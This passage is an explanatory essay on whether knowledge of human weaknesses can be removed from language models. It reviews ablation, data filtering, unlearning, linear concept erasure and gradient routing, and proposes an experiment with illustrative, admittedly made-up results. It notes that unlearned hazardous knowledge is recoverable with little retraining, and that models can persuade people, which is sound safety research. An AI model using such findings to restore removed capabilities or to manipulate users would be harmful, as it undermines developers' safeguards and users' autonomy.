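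Veloso and Schütze (2026), in *GKnow*, tested whether gender stereotypes can be separated from factual knowledge of gender in Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-7B. They looked for circuits, the smallest sets of connections that reproduce at least 80% of a model's behaviour on a task. In Llama, the circuit that inferred gender from stereotypes also fully reproduced the model's performance when a pronoun indicated the gender. When they ablated the neurons most responsible for stereotypes, both models also became much worse at predicting gender from words like "woman". They conclude that ablation is an unreliable way to remove bias.

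*Understanding and Mitigating Gender Bias in LLMs via Interpretable Neuron Editing* (2025) suggests one reason for such damage. It found that some neurons behind gender bias respond to words like "nurse", while others are general neurons the model also needs for common tasks. Deleting both groups would harm the model's performance on those tasks, but deleting only the first group might leave some of the bias.

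Veloso and Schütze also found that some tests of bias fail to detect the damage. A model that has lost all knowledge of gender will stop assuming that nurses are women, so it looks less biased. Similarly, an assistant that no longer understood people at all might pass a test for manipulation.

The comparison isn't exact. Facts and stereotypes about gender lead to the same few words, so it isn't surprising that they share circuits. Dana's values and weaknesses often matter for different predictions, such as which savings plan she would choose and when she will buy boots, so they might be easier to separate. But gender is a far narrower subject than human weakness, and a developer can list most of the words involved.

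### Leaving text out of training

The most direct way to keep knowledge out of a model is to leave the relevant text out of its training data. O'Brien and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, did this for biological threats, training models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on filtered data. The models resisted relearning the subject through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (pieces of text) about it. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

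This is probably the best evidence that developers can keep a dangerous subject out of a language model, but biological threats are a specialised subject. Few novels, emails or advertisements mention them, but many show someone giving in to temptation, flattery or fear. Suppose 100 million of a billion training documents contain something useful about human weakness. A filter that caught 99% of them would still miss a million. A stricter filter would remove much of what the model could learn about values, because a story about a man who gambles away his rent also shows that he wanted to keep his home.

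Even a small remainder might matter. In experiments by Kumar and colleagues, a model's beliefs about users shifted even when documents about exploitative users made up only 1% of the training text. This is only suggestive, because they retrained a finished model and measured its beliefs about people's motives, not its knowledge of how to influence people.

O'Brien and colleagues also found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information that appeared in the conversation. This is probably a bigger problem for Dana's assistant, which reads her transactions and messages every day, than for a model filtered for biological weapons knowledge, because few users have instructions for such a weapon to give it.

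### Unlearning after training

Unlearning is an attempt to remove knowledge from a finished model. Developers collect one set of texts to forget and another to retain, then train the model to do badly on the first without changing much on the second. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) did this by scrambling a model's activations when it read hazardous material and preserving them when it read ordinary text. The model's score on questions about hazardous biology and computer security fell close to chance, while its general knowledge was mostly unaffected.

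However, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, recovered most of the knowledge by training the model on just ten unrelated examples. This kind of unlearning seems to leave knowledge in the model but make it hard to reach.

Texts about people are hard to sort into a set to forget and a set to retain, because many contain both kinds of knowledge. From the sentence "She'd promised herself only one more episode, but it ended on a cliff-hanger," a model can learn both what she wanted and what overcame her resolve. Putting the sentence in the set to forget would train the model to do badly on both, while putting it in the set to retain would protect the knowledge that cliff-hangers can overcome resolve. A developer could write artificial texts about only one or the other, but most of what the model knows came from texts that mix them.

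### Erasing a direction

Linear concept erasure changes a model's activations instead of its parameters. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula for changing activations as little as possible so that no linear probe can detect a chosen concept. A linear probe makes its prediction from a weighted sum of the activations. If the average activations are the same for people with a trait and people without it, such a probe can do no better than one that ignores the activations.

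Suppose a model represents each user with two numbers. Users who give in to countdown clocks average (3, 1), and users who don't average (1, 1). Only the first number distinguishes the two groups, so deleting it removes the model's information about this trait and leaves the second number unchanged. But if the first number also represents how much a user wants the boots being sold, deleting it also removes some of the model's information about the user's preferences.

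This loss could be large. Holmov and colleagues found that the directions for trust in AI and for intent have a cosine similarity of 0.91, so deleting one leaves the other with only √(1 − 0.91²) of its length, or about 41%. An assistant that lost the direction for trust in AI would therefore lose most of the direction for intent, which it uses to decide what to refuse.

Erasure also removes only what a linear probe can find, and a language model can also use nonlinear calculations. If developers erase a trait at one layer, the model can recompute it at a later one from the words of the conversation, which are still there. Developers could repeat the erasure at every layer, but each repetition risks removing more of what the model needs.

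### Training knowledge into a removable part

Gradient routing tries to control where a model stores knowledge during training. Each training text produces a gradient, which specifies how to adjust every parameter so that the model predicts the text better. In ordinary training, the gradient can change the whole network. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) let chosen texts change only a chosen part of the network, then deleted that part. In one test, they trained a small model on children's stories and confined the updates from stories about forests to the part they later deleted.

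The method's main attraction is that it can work even if developers label only some of the relevant texts. Once the removable part has begun to specialise in a subject, it tends to absorb related unlabelled material too. This would help isolate knowledge of human weaknesses, since nobody could label every example.

But the removable part learns whatever is in the texts developers choose for it. If they send it love letters and advertisements because both contain persuasion, it will also learn what people hope for and what they buy. Developers might get better results from pairs of texts that differ only in technique, such as the same offer with and without a countdown clock. The method also has to start early in training, so it can't repair a model whose knowledge of people is already spread throughout its network.

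Of the four methods, gradient routing seems best suited to knowledge this widespread. But none of them prevents a model from inferring Dana's weaknesses again from her spending. Removing its ability to notice patterns in her spending would also stop it from noticing that she overspends after a bad week. Removing the knowledge of her weaknesses could still help, because the assistant would have to collect more evidence before it could infer them.

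### How to test separability directly

No published experiment seems to have removed a model's ability to predict influence and then measured its ability to predict preferences. Such an experiment would need data on both from the same people.

Suppose researchers recruited 2,000 people and gave each person time to think before choosing between savings plans. They could ask again two weeks later to see how consistent the answers were. They could then show each person a randomly chosen message, such as a plain offer or the same offer with a countdown clock, and record who bought something.

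Without the random choice, a model could seem good at predicting influence just by knowing who already wanted the boots. If 18% buy after the plain offer and 30% after the clock, the clock adds 12 percentage points. Researchers can't measure this effect for Dana alone, so the model would predict which message works better on people like her.

The researchers would compare at least four versions of a model:

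- the original
- one without knowledge of influence
- one without an equal amount of knowledge about something unrelated, such as chemistry, to show how much damage removal does in general
- one without knowledge of preferences, to show whether separation works in both directions

They would then ask every version which of two plans a person prefers, and which of two messages had more effect on a group. The table shows made-up results and how to interpret them. Guessing would get half of the answers right. The last column shows the results when the questions about influence are asked again after the model has seen 20 examples of how people responded to messages.

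| Possible result | Preferences | Influence | Influence after 20 examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 80% | 70% | 74% |
| Removal works and lasts | 79% | 52% | 55% |
| Removal works but the model relearns quickly | 79% | 52% | 72% |
| The two kinds of knowledge are entangled | 61% | 52% | 55% |

The result could depend on which participants are chosen. Someone who badly wants boots is likely to respond to almost any advertisement for them, so a model could use her preferences to answer questions about influence. The data should therefore include people who want the boots but ignore a countdown clock, and people who hardly want them but buy when rushed.

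The test should also use natural conversations. Holmov and colleagues trained one set of probes on explicit statements such as "I don't have much money". In Llama, these probes scored 0.99 out of 1 on similar statements but 0.43 on ordinary conversations, where guessing would score about 0.34. A method that removes a model's response to "I'm an impulsive shopper" might therefore not remove its response to signs of impulsiveness in Dana's messages.

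Besides testing the model on the two kinds of question, the researchers would have to check whether it still follows ambiguous instructions and can still help someone plan around her own impulses. They should try to bring the knowledge back with a little further training, including on unrelated text, though failure wouldn't prove that the knowledge was gone. They should also let the model try to persuade volunteers, because a model that can't predict what will influence people might still be good at influencing them, as o3's results in MindGames suggest.

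The data for the test would be hazardous, like the conversations labelled with changes in participants' opinions that the UK AI Security Institute mostly withholds. The institute could use those conversations for the influence half of the test without releasing them, but it would still have to find out what the participants wanted on reflection.
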